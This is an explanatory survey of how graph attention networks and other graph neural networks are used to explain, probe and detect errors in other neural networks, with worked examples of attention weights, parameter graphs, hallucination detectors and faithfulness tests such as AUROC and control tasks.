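# Graph attention networks as explainers of neural network behaviour: methods, limits and how explanations are checked

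## What is a graph attention network, and what does it mean for one network to explain another?

A graph attention network (GAT) is a neural network that works on a graph, which is a set of nodes and the links between them, and learns how much weight each node gives to each of its neighbours. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for data made up of linked items, such as papers that cite one another or proteins that interact. Neural networks also consist of linked parts, and researchers have begun to use GATs and related networks to explain how other neural networks behave.

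The target network is the trained network whose behaviour someone wants to explain. The explainer is the method, or the second network, that produces the explanation. A trained explainer is one that learns its own parameters from data. It can make mistakes like any other trained network, and these are harder to notice than a wrong label on a photograph because the user usually doesn't know the right explanation.

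### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and the links, or edges, between pairs of them. Each node has node features, a list of numbers that describes it. Links can also have features and directions. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,708 scientific documents, the links are 5,429 citations, and each document has 1,433 features that record its words.

A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node of a graph from the states of its neighbours, a step called message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives a general form for it that covers at least eight earlier models. Write $s_i(t)$ for the state of node $i$ after $t$ steps, $N_i$ for its neighbours and $x_{ij}$ for the features of the link between $i$ and $j$. Then

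$$s_i(t+1) = U_t\Big(s_i(t),\ \sum_{j \in N_i} M_t\big(s_i(t),\, s_j(t),\, x_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

The function $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U_t$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's own state. If the task concerns the whole graph, a readout function turns the final node states into one output. These functions are all learned during training.

After $k$ rounds, a node's state depends on nodes up to $k$ links away. Every node uses the same $M_t$ and $U_t$, so the number of learned parameters does not grow with the graph, and a GNN trained on some graphs can run on others of a different size. This lets researchers train an explainer on small target networks and then try it on a larger one.

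### The graph attention layer

A simple GNN might average the messages from all neighbours. A GAT layer uses learned weights instead. It starts by multiplying the features $h_i$ of every node by one shared matrix $W$, which turns $F$ numbers per node into $F'$ numbers. It then computes a raw score for each pair of linked nodes $i$ and $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\right).$$

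The symbol $\|$ means joining two lists end to end, and $a$ is a learned list of $2F'$ numbers. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The layer computes scores only for a node's direct neighbours and the node itself. This restriction is how the layer uses the graph's structure.

Raw scores can have any size, so the layer passes them through a softmax over the neighbourhood $N_i$, which here includes node $i$:

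$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(e_{ik})}.$$

The result $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share between 0 and 1 that one neighbour's message receives in the node's update. The shares in a neighbourhood add up to 1. The new state of the node is the weighted sum

$$h'_i = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function.

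If a neighbourhood has three nodes with raw scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If $W h_j$ is a single number for each node, with values 1, 2 and 3, the weighted sum is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.09 × 3, or about 1.42. An unweighted average would be 2.

Now delete the node with score 0. The other two weights rise to about 0.73 and 0.27, although nothing about those two nodes has changed. Adding 100 to all three raw scores, on the other hand, changes no weight at all. An attention weight therefore compares a message with the other messages in the same neighbourhood, and a weight of 0.3 among three neighbours does not mean the same as a weight of 0.3 among forty. (This also makes the GAT layer a slight stretch of the general formula above, in which each message depends only on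 one pair of nodes and their link.)

A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$. With $K$ heads, the layer joins the results into $KF'$ numbers per node, or averages them if it is the last layer. Veličković and colleagues found that using several heads made training more stable.

They also tested whether the learned weights improved predictions. On a set of protein graphs, one for each of 24 human tissues, they trained a GAT and an otherwise identical network that gave every neighbour the same weight, then scored both on two tissues not used in training. The GAT reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false labels, and is at best 1) of 0.973, against 0.934 for equal weights. This shows that unequal weights helped the network predict, but not whether a particular weight can help a reader understand why the network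 gave its answer. The paper left that question to future work, and researchers have since disputed it.

### Three roles for a graph attention network

Explanation and GATs meet in the literature in three different arrangements, and they are easy to confuse.

A GAT can be the target network. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark built on chemical data, runs a range of explainers on several kinds of GNN, including GATs. The explainer is separate from the target and need not be a graph network. *MINAR* (2026) also treats GNNs as the target, using methods from research on language models to search for their working parts.

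A GAT can also explain itself, without a second network, when a person reads its attention weights as an explanation of its output. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this that accounts for a GAT with several layers using the same link more than once. In the paper's example, a two-layer GAT classifies node 27, and the link from node 40 to node 27 affects the result along two routes. In the last layer, the link has a weight of 0.25 and feeds the result directly. In the first layer, it has a weight of 0.9, but that message then has to pass through node 27's link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The method multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. The usual shortcut, averaging the link's weights over the two layers,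 gives 0.575 because it doesn't account for how much of the first layer's message gets through.

Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025) compare both arrangements in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*. Their network uses GATv2, a later variant of the GAT layer, to work out a position in an office from the objects nearby. They examined it with three outside methods and with its own attention weights, then ranked the kinds of object by how far each method's scores shifted when they deleted that kind. In all three runs, trash cans came first under integrated gradients, one of the outside methods, and couches came first under the attention weights. Both rankings look reasonable, and a reader can't tell from the rankings alone which one to believe.

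When a graph network explains a different network, each has its own learned parameters, and the explainer's are trained for a separate purpose. For example, in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) turn a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, into a graph and train a GNN to mark the links that matter for a given task. The GNN's output is the explanation of the transformer. The GNN's own attention weights, if it has any, describe only how it reached that output.

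### What an explainer produces

Some explainers train a second model, called a surrogate, to give the same outputs as the target network, in the hope that it will be easier to understand. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025), which reviews such methods for use in ecology, describes two that train a GNN to imitate another GNN. RelEx trains the surrogate and then looks for the smallest set of links that preserves the prediction. DnX trains its surrogate by distillation, which means training it on the original network's outputs. *B-XAIC Dataset* points out that these methods explain the surrogate rather than the target network, and that the explanations may get worse wherever the surrogate cannot copy the target.

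Another common output is a mask, a set of scores or yes/no choices that marks which parts of an input or a network to keep. A mask over a molecule might keep one ring of atoms and drop the rest. The explainer, or whoever checks it, can still run the target network itself on what the mask keeps and look at the result.

A circuit is a sparse part of a network's computation graph that suffices to reproduce a given behaviour. A predicted circuit is a mask over the links in that graph. Tan and colleagues use pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, such as a question about the capital of France and the same question about Italy. For each link in the transformer's graph, the mask is 1 if the link keeps its signal from the clean run and 0 if it receives the signal from the corrupted run instead. Activation patching means replacing an internal signal in one run with the corresponding signal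 from another to see whether the output changes. If the 1s mark a true circuit, the model should still behave as it did on the clean prompt when every other link is patched.

The loosest kind of explanation is a score for a behaviour. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) converts a language model's run into a graph whose nodes are tokens (words or pieces of words) and whose links follow the model's attention. A GNN then processes the graph to detect hallucinations, which are incorrect or unsupported content. Such a score can be useful, and it depends on the model's internals, but it doesn't identify what caused the hallucination.

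Explainers also differ in when they are fitted. GNNExplainer, an early method for GNNs, optimizes a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer is called amortized because it trains one mask generator over many inputs and can then explain a new input without being fitted again. But when Tan and colleagues adapted it to transformers, they had to fit it separately to each combination of model and task. Their own method, Graph Circuit Learning, is amortized in a stronger sense, since it trains one GNN over many such combinations and then applies it to models and tasks outside the training set.

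Amortization saves work on each new case and lets the explainer reuse patterns from earlier ones. However, Graph Circuit Learning needs training cases where the correct circuit is already known, and ordinary trained networks don't come with that information. An amortized explainer can also do well by learning what explanations in its training set tend to look like, while making little use of the target network. Some explainers have learned to encode the answer in which parts they select.

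### Why graphs, and which graph networks

One argument for using a graph network as the explainer is that the thing to be explained is already a graph. A transformer's attention heads and other blocks can serve as nodes, with the pathways between them as links. The attention between tokens can also be treated as a graph. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) uses the tokens of a text as nodes and derives the length of each link from how strongly one token attends to another. A graph network can take such graphs as input directly, whatever their size.

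The other argument is that the parts of a network interact, so that a method which scores each part alone can miss something. Suppose two pathways carry the same piece of information, and the network needs only one of them. Patching either pathway changes nothing, and patching both ruins the output. Scored one at a time, both look useless. Tan and colleagues measure this with an interaction term. If $\delta_S$ is the change in the model's task score after patching the set of links $S$, the interaction between links 1 and 2 is

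$$I(1,2) = \delta_{\{1,2\}} - \delta_{\{1\}} - \delta_{\{2\}}.$$

It is zero when the two effects simply add up. For two links that feed the same component, they prove that small patches interact by approximately

$$\Delta m_1^\top \, Q \, \Delta m_2,$$

where $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ are the changes in the two messages at one position in the text, and $Q$ holds the second derivatives of the task score with respect to the component's input. A case with single numbers shows where the term comes from. Let the task score be $u^2$, with $u$ as the input. Changing $u$ by $d_1$ and $d_2$ together, and subtracting the two separate effects, leaves $2d_1d_2$, which is $d_1$ times the second derivative 2 times $d_2$. No score for link 1 alone can contain that product.

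The proof assumes a smooth task score and small changes, so it illustrates the problem but does not cover every network. It also supports considering links jointly, which a GNN does by passing messages between them, but it gives no particular reason to prefer attention over other kinds of message passing.

Most systems in this line of work use message-passing layers other than GAT. Tan and colleagues compared GAT layers with three alternatives, and in their main evaluation cross-validation (repeated trials on held-back parts of the training cases) selected a graph convolutional network, or GCN. A GCN also weights its messages, but by a fixed formula based on how many links the two nodes have. When the researchers measured performance over a finer range of cut-offs, cross-validation selected a GAT version instead. Much of what they and others have found should therefore apply to GATs, including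 the ways of turning a network into a graph, the kinds of output and the tests that an explanation has to pass. The exception is anything that depends on learned attention weights, which a GCN lacks.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how well it reflects the model's reasoning process, which here means what the target network actually computes. An explanation can have either quality without the other, though people often confuse the two.

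Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what a model relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they make better decisions than they would without it. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human opinion can test faithfulness. A person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

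A surrogate raises the same problem. Its agreement with the target network, the rate at which their outputs match, is easy to measure. But as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, treating agreement as faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption fails even for pocket calculators, since one that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks the answer up in a table will agree on every product. Low agreement is evidence against a surrogate, but high agreement does not show how either network arrives at its output.

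No explanation much simpler than a large network can match the network in every case, so a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness would reject all such explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by task or input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and adds that a check is useful only if it could have refuted the explanation.

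*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures of faithfulness, called consistency and sufficiency. For example, a classifier might label photographs by landscape, and an explainer might justify the label "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that a photograph chosen from those with the same explanation also gets the same label. If ten equally likely photographs have the zebra explanation and the classifier labels nine of them savannah, each of the nine has a consistency of 0.9. Sufficiency is the same probability calculated over every photograph that contains a zebra, including those for which the explainer gave another reason, such as a baobab tree. Both measures depend on which photographs come up in practice, so an explainer may need to be checked again on new data.

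Dasgupta and colleagues show that average consistency equals the accuracy with which someone could guess the label from the explanation alone. A trained explainer could therefore score a perfect 1 by using a different meaningless code word for each label. Low consistency can expose a bad explanation, but a perfect score does not establish that the classifier looked for zebras.

### Scoring against a known answer

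Researchers can test an explainer more directly if they have trained a known circuit into the target network, as in the cases that Tan and colleagues use. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against answer keys that people write, because these record what a model ought to do. A trained-in circuit avoids this problem because it describes the network's actual mechanism.

The usual measure in such tests is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. For circuits, the items are links, and the true ones are those that belong to the circuit. A value of 0.5 is what random ranking would give on average, and 1 is perfect.

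AUROC can overstate an explainer's accuracy when few links belong to the circuit. Suppose 5 of 100 links belong to it, and the explainer ranks five wrong links first, the five correct ones next and the other 90 last. Each correct link outranks 90 of the 95 wrong ones, so the AUROC is about 0.95, but none of the top five links is correct. Tan and colleagues found a milder version of this. The median circuit in their test cases contained 5.7% of the links, and their selected GNN reached a median AUROC of 0.946. When it could choose no more links than the true circuit had, the median share of correct links among its choices was 53%.

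## What can a graph network read from another network's weights, activations and attention?

A graph network can use only the information in its graph, so the choice of nodes and links limits what an explanation can include, even before training. A graph of weights describes a network independently of any input, while a graph of activations or attention describes a single run. This table compares four common choices.

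| Graph | Nodes | Links | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter graph | Neurons, with their biases | Connections, with their weights | What happens on a particular input |
| Neuron activation graph | Neurons | Connections, with the sending neuron's output | The weights, and every other input |
| Token graph | Tokens of the prompt and response | Attention between tokens | The weights, and most of the processing inside each layer |
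| Attribution graph | Learned features, tokens, outputs and error terms | Estimated effect of one node on another in one run | How the attention pattern arose |

Other explainers use whole attention heads as nodes, to search for circuits, or use the concepts that appear in an image.

### Weights as a graph

The simplest way to give one network's weights to another is to write them out as a long list. The trouble is that hidden neurons have no natural order. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

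$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

Consider a network with one input, $x$, and two hidden neurons that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Neuron B has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of −1. Listing the incoming weights, then the biases, then the outgoing weights gives (2, 1, −1, 0, 3, −1). If B comes first, the list is (1, 2, 0, −1, −1, 3). Every position holds a different number, but the function is the same, and both versions output 7 when $x$ is 2. An explainer trained on such lists could describe the same function differently depending on the order. Training could include reordered copies, but a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each has about 13 trillion orderings.

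*Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a graph. Each neuron becomes a node that holds its bias, and each connection becomes a link that holds its weight. In the example, the output node adds the messages from A and B, so their order doesn't matter. The graph still records which weights belong together. Swapping the incoming weights and biases of A and B but not their outgoing weights would change the graph, and the output for $x = 2$ would be 3 instead of 7.

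*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach. *CrossGMN* (2026) restates that paper's result that, for a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers), the relabellings that preserve the parameter graph are exactly the reorderings of hidden neurons. The graph therefore treats only those reorderings as equivalent.

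Swapping two input neurons or two output neurons usually changes the function a network computes, so Kofinas and colleagues give each of these neurons its own learned label, while all the neurons in a hidden layer share one. They tested the labels on the task of identifying a handwritten digit from the weights of a small network that stores an image of it. Without the labels, accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points for one version of their method and 14.5 for the other.

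The plain GAT layer would not work on such a graph, because it computes its scores and messages from node features alone. The weights sit on the links and would never enter the calculation. Kofinas and colleagues used a message-passing GNN that also updates link features, and a transformer whose attention takes link features into account. In the GNN, the message between two nodes with states $s_i$ and $s_j$ and link features $x_{ij}$ is

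$$m_{ij} = \phi_{\text{scale}}(x_{ij}) \odot \phi_m\big([s_i \,\|\, s_j]\big) + \phi_{\text{shift}}(x_{ij}),$$

where the $\phi$ functions are learned and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The multiplication is there because the target network also multiplies each activation by a weight, and the GNN can imitate that step more easily if it has a similar operation.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) explains that, like reordering, scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and bias and scaling down its outgoing weights to match leaves the function unchanged. For example, neuron A could have an incoming weight of 20, a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.3, and $f$ would be the same. But the numbers in the parameter graph would differ, so a graph network that handles reordering perfectly can still give different outputs for the same function. Some other designs also build in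 this scaling symmetry.

Kofinas and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how well an image classifier would do on new images, using only its parameters. They measured success with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree on every pair. On a collection of classifiers with the same architecture, their transformer reached 0.935, while a method that used only statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread of the weights, reached 0.915. Most of what could be predicted about these classifiers could therefore be predicted without knowing which neuron connects to which.

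The gap was wider on a new collection of 2,800 classifiers with varying layouts, where the transformer scored 0.817 and the layer statistics 0.719. Part of that advantage came from giving the transformer each neuron's activation function as input. Without this information, its score fell to 0.728, while the GNN version's fell less, from 0.804 to 0.778. Both models predict a classifier's performance but don't identify the weights responsible for it.

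Parameter graphs also grow quickly. An MLP's graph has one link per weight, so the same scheme would give a seven-billion-weight language model billions of links. Kofinas and colleagues worked out how to represent transformers but ran their experiments only on MLPs and convolutional image networks. For the convolutional networks, they used one node for each channel (a filtered version of the image) instead of one for each neuron at each position.

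### Neuron activations on one input

A parameter graph can include some activations. Kofinas and colleagues pass a few learned inputs through each target network and store every neuron's response on its node, which improved their results on networks that store images. But they use the same inputs for every target, so these responses help characterise the network as a whole. Explaining one answer requires a graph built from the run that produced it.

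Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior*, built such a graph to detect adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network answer wrongly. The graph covers only the final, fully connected layers of a network that sorts breast tissue images into cancer and non-cancer. These layers act on features that an earlier part of the network extracts from the image. In this "behavior graph", the neurons are nodes and each connection carries the activation of the neuron that sends it. The graph omits the connection's weight, so two connections from the same neuron look alike even if one affects the next layer far more than the other.

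The researchers then gave each neuron several attributes:

- Influence is 1 if the neuron is among the most active in its layer, and 0 otherwise.
- Input proportion is the share of its incoming activations that are not zero.
- Specialization, which has one value per class, is how often the neuron ranks among its layer's ten most active for images of that class.
- Impact compares the neuron's activation with what it receives.

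A GCN used these attributes and the connections to label each image as adversarial or not. The training and test data combined original images with images altered by three standard attacks. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues report that the method detected adversarial images better than similar defences.

Two of the attributes carry less information than their names suggest. To compute impact, the researchers first divide each activation by the total for its layer, so that the shares $\alpha$ in every layer add up to 1. For a neuron $n$ that receives input from $m$ neurons, the impact is

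$$\iota_n = \alpha_n - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k.$$

The sum is always 1, so the last term is always $1/m$. With 200 neurons in the previous layer, the calculation subtracts 0.005 for every image, so impact is just the neuron's own share minus a constant. The layers in this target use a sigmoid function, which never outputs exactly zero, so input proportion is always 1 for a neuron that receives only sigmoid outputs. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

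The connections among those neurons are also the same for every image. The graph determines which activations the GCN combines, but images differ mostly in their activations. If the detector does well, this shows that adversarial examples change the activations in a detectable way, but not which neurons changed the predicted class. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues leave that question to future work.

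### CHARM and the attention between tokens

CHARM, a hallucination detector by Frasca and colleagues, runs a GNN on a graph of tokens. The link between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ carries the attention scores from every head in every layer, or 1,024 scores for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Each node's features are the token's attention scores to itself and, optionally, its activations at a chosen layer.

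Almost every token attends at least slightly to every earlier one, so the full graph is dense. CHARM sets every score at or below a threshold to zero and removes a link when all of its scores are zero. In most experiments the threshold is 0.05. On one dataset, this left an average of 14,884 links per graph and used 104 megabytes of memory, compared with 197,785 links and 1,177 megabytes at a threshold of 0.001. Detection was about equally good at both thresholds. However, the 0.05 threshold can hide a real pattern, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens gives each a score of 0.01, and all of these scores are set to zero.

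CHARM then runs up to three rounds of message passing. In the notation used earlier for GNNs, the update is

$$s_i(t+1) = U_t\Big(\Big[s_i(t)\ \Big\|\ \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} M_t\big([s_j(t)\,\|\,x_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}]\big)\Big]\Big).$$

Here $N_i$ contains the earlier tokens still linked to token $i$, $x_{ij}$ holds the remaining attention scores, and $p_{ij}$ marks whether token $j$ belongs to the prompt or the response. The functions $M_t$ and $U_t$ are small learned networks. After the last round, CHARM either scores each token or averages the token states and scores the whole response.

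CHARM uses general message passing and is not a GAT. It computes no attention weights of its own, and the factor $1/|N_i|$ gives every neighbour's message the same share. The language model's attention scores enter as data on the links, so a large score can change what a message contains but doesn't change its share.

Frasca and colleagues prove that this kind of network can reproduce earlier detectors, including Lookback Lens, which tests whether a model looks back at the prompt or mainly at its own response. For one attention head and one response token, let $P$ be the average attention to prompt tokens and $R$ the average attention to earlier response tokens. The feature is

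$$\ell = \frac{P}{P + R}.$$

If four prompt tokens receive 0.4 of a head's attention in total and two earlier response tokens receive 0.3, then the mean attention per prompt token, $P$, is 0.1, the mean per response token, $R$, is 0.15, and the ratio $\ell = P/(P+R)$ is 0.4. Lookback Lens computes $\ell$ for every head and uses the values as inputs to a linear classifier.

The proof constructs suitable functions for a single round. The message function puts attention to the prompt and attention to the response in separate slots using $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + p - 1)$. This returns the attention score $x$ when the marker $p$ is 1, and returns 0 when $p$ is 0 because no attention score exceeds 1. Adding up the messages gives the total attention and number of tokens in each group. The update function then divides each total by the number of tokens and forms the ratio. A small network can approximate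 this as closely as desired if the texts have a maximum length.

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them or how a trained CHARM reaches its scores. The construction in the proof also sums messages and applies no threshold, whereas the models in the experiments averaged messages and removed weak links.

### What CHARM's scores show

Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on five datasets. NQ (answers to questions about a document) and CNN (news summaries) contain text from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, with a label for each token. Movies (film facts), WinoBias (gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to) and Math (arithmetic) contain text from Mistral-7B-instruct, with a label for each response. The table gives AUROC, with the best earlier attention-based detector in the last column. An activation probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations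 at one layer.

| Dataset | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, with layer-24 activations | Best activation probe | Best earlier attention method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.748 | 0.722 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| CNN | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.744 |
| Movies | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.730 |
| WinoBias | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.741 |
| Math | 0.765 | 0.808 | 0.781 | 0.736 |

A version of CHARM scored highest on every dataset, often by a small margin. On Movies, a linear classifier given a fixed average of neighbouring tokens' self-attention reached 0.786, so the learned message passing added less than 0.02. Adding activations helped on WinoBias and Math but hurt on NQ and CNN. Frasca and colleagues suggest that attention holds most of the signal on NQ and CNN, where the correct facts are already in the prompt, and that the extra features make the detector more likely to fit chance patterns.

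They also trained a version without the graph, which processes each token's features separately and then, for Math, averages the results. AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on CNN and from 0.817 to 0.806 on Math (using activations from layer 32). They conclude that the graph structure matters. However, removing the links also removes the attention scores stored on them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing the connections from the effect of losing the scores. Keeping the scores but attaching them to randomly chosen pairs of tokens would be a cleaner test.

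CHARM does worse when it is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. It scored 0.641 on CNN after training on NQ and 0.655 on NQ after training on CNN, about 0.11 and 0.09 lower than with training on the same dataset. Lookback Lens scored higher than CHARM in the first direction, at 0.686, and lower in the second, at 0.620. Some loss is normal when the task changes between answering questions and writing summaries, but CHARM would probably have lost less if it had found a general mechanism behind hallucination. At least part of what it learned is therefore probably specific to the dataset.

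### Graph attention as a proposed remedy

Kurra, Ruksana and Vishal (2026), in *Unmasking Hallucinations*, do use a GAT layer, and they make a stronger claim. They describe their system as a causal graph attention network that both traces hallucinations and reduces them. It defines a Causal Contribution Score for each output token, which multiplies the attention to each input token by a gradient-based measure of that token's influence and adds up the products:

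$$\mathrm{CCS}(y_i) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} I_{ij}.$$

The GAT layer sits inside the language model's attention module. It reduces the weight of tokens with low scores, by a factor that depends on how well retrieved documents support them. The full system is therefore a modified language model, not a separate explainer.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-medium with this layer and an extra training term they call causal regularization. They measured hallucination and factual accuracy on two question-answering datasets, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. The hallucination rate was 34.2% for the baseline model, 27.5% for a model with retrieved documents and 19.7% for the full system. Factual accuracy was 61.8%, 68.4% and 79.8%, respectively. The figures combine both datasets and have no error ranges. The fall from 27.5% to 19.7% is a relative reduction of 28.4%, slightly more than the 27.8% reported in the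 abstract.

These results are for the whole system, and no experiment isolates the effect of the GAT layer from the effects of fine-tuning, the retrieved documents or the extra training term. Kurra and colleagues interpret the token score as causal, but no experiment tests that interpretation. Reducing a token's weight does intervene in the computation, but it would support the causal interpretation only if reducing the weight of low-scoring tokens helped more than reducing the weight of randomly chosen ones. They don't report that comparison. They do plot the scores before and after reweighting, but a change there mainly shows that the layer altered the quantity it was built to act on.

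### CodeCircuit and the structure of attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to include causal structure from the start. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict whether each line of code from a language model is correct, without running the code. Building such a graph requires a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP block inside the transformer using a small number of active features at a time. The graph's nodes are these features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens, and error nodes, which represent whatever part of the block's output the transcoder fails to reproduce.

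The link from node $i$ to node $j$ carries the estimated contribution of one to the other:

$$w_{ij} = a_i \, v_{\text{in},j}^\top \, J_{ij} \, v_{\text{out},i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of node $i$, $v_{\text{out},i}$ is the direction in which it changes the model's internal state, and $v_{\text{in},j}$ is the direction node $j$ responds to. The matrix $J_{ij}$ describes how the change travels between them. The calculation holds the attention pattern fixed at its values from the original run. This makes the contributions linear, but the graph then can't show why the model attended where it did.

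CodeCircuit reduces each graph to a list of statistics, such as the number of active features, the density of links and the total effect of the error nodes. It then trains boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) on these statistics, instead of giving the graph to a GNN. The statistics do not preserve the identity of individual features. On code from Gemma-2-2B-it, CodeCircuit reached an AUROC of 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++. Methods based on the model's confidence or on changes in its internal state reached at most about 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59.

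The labels make these scores harder to interpret. GPT-4o marked each line as right or wrong, and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, even when they contain no error themselves. The text is also longer for later lines, which could affect statistics such as the number of active features. A classifier could gain accuracy just by estimating how far into the program a line is. He and colleagues found that AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer. They attribute this to richer internal activity, but the labelling rule could also contribute. None of their baselines uses the line number alone, which would have been an easy check.

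The transfer results support only a modest version of the paper's claim that the signals are robust across programming languages. On Python, a classifier scored 0.554 when trained on Java and 0.532 when trained on C++, compared with 0.799 when trained on Python itself. The model's own confidence scored 0.513. The best transfer result was 0.622, from Python to Java.

He and colleagues also report intervening on the model after it wrote a binary search with the line `high = mid`, which can make the program loop forever. They used the attribution graph to identify a feature that they interpreted as a tendency towards "greedy matching". When they set this feature to zero and reran the model, it wrote `high = mid - 1`, which is correct.

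This is better evidence than any of the detection scores because it shows that changing the feature changed the line. But it is a single worked case, with no success rate and no reported results from suppressing other features of similar size. It also doesn't establish that "greedy matching" is the right description of the feature. The result supports the attribution graph more than the classifier, since the classifier uses summary statistics and never selected that feature.

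### From detecting an error to explaining it

All these detectors learn from labels that record whether an output was wrong but not why, so a detector can use anything that correlates with errors. A long response, an unusual name or a difficult topic may make a mistake more likely and also be detectable in a language model's activations. A detector that relies on these features can predict errors without identifying the step that went wrong.

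A sufficiently powerful detector can also learn things that the target network never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal states. When a probe identified parts of speech accurately, for example, researchers often concluded that the network encoded grammar. Hewitt and Liang added a control task in which they gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The network can't have encoded these labels, since they were assigned after it was trained, so a probe that learns them must have memorised which label goes with each word.

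Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity. Suppose two probes both reach 95% on parts of speech, but one reaches 60% on the random labels and the other 90%. Their selectivities are 35 and 5 points, so the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that considering selectivity can change a conclusion. In ELMo, an earlier language network, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

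Researchers could apply the same control to CHARM by giving each word in NQ a random "hallucinated" or "sound" label, retraining the detector and measuring how well it learned the labels. Activations contain a lot of information about which word is present, so the version of CHARM that uses them might learn the random labels well. Frasca and colleagues don't report such a test, but they did guard against a simpler kind of memorisation by keeping all the tokens of a response in the same part of the data. The original split for NQ and CNN could put passages from one response in both the training and test sets.

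A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so high selectivity doesn't show that the information affects the output. If we change the outgoing weight of neuron B in the earlier example from −1 to 0, the neuron still computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and a probe could read that value perfectly, but B can no longer affect the output. No score for how well a detector reads a signal can reveal this, so somebody has to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

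In *Graph-based Neural Modules to Inspect Attention-based Architectures*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2022) proposed attaching a graph network to a language model. The graph network would turn some of the model's internal state into a graph that people can read, and any edit to the graph would also change the model. Editing the graph would therefore test its accuracy, since a graph that misdescribed the model would presumably lead to the wrong change in output. The paper contains no experiments. Carvalho and colleagues also point out that the graph network would itself be a black box and would need its own measures of trustworthiness. They hope to keep it small enough to audit.

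The missing evidence for CHARM could come from changing attention inside the language model. The detector would first have to select a small set of links as responsible for a hallucinated token. Researchers would then change the attention on those links and have the model generate the token again. For comparison, they would make equally large changes to links the detector rates as unimportant. If changing the selected links removed the hallucination much more often, across many responses not used in training, that would be good evidence that those links explain it. If both changes removed it equally often, CHARM could still be a good detector, but its choice of links would not explain the hallucination.

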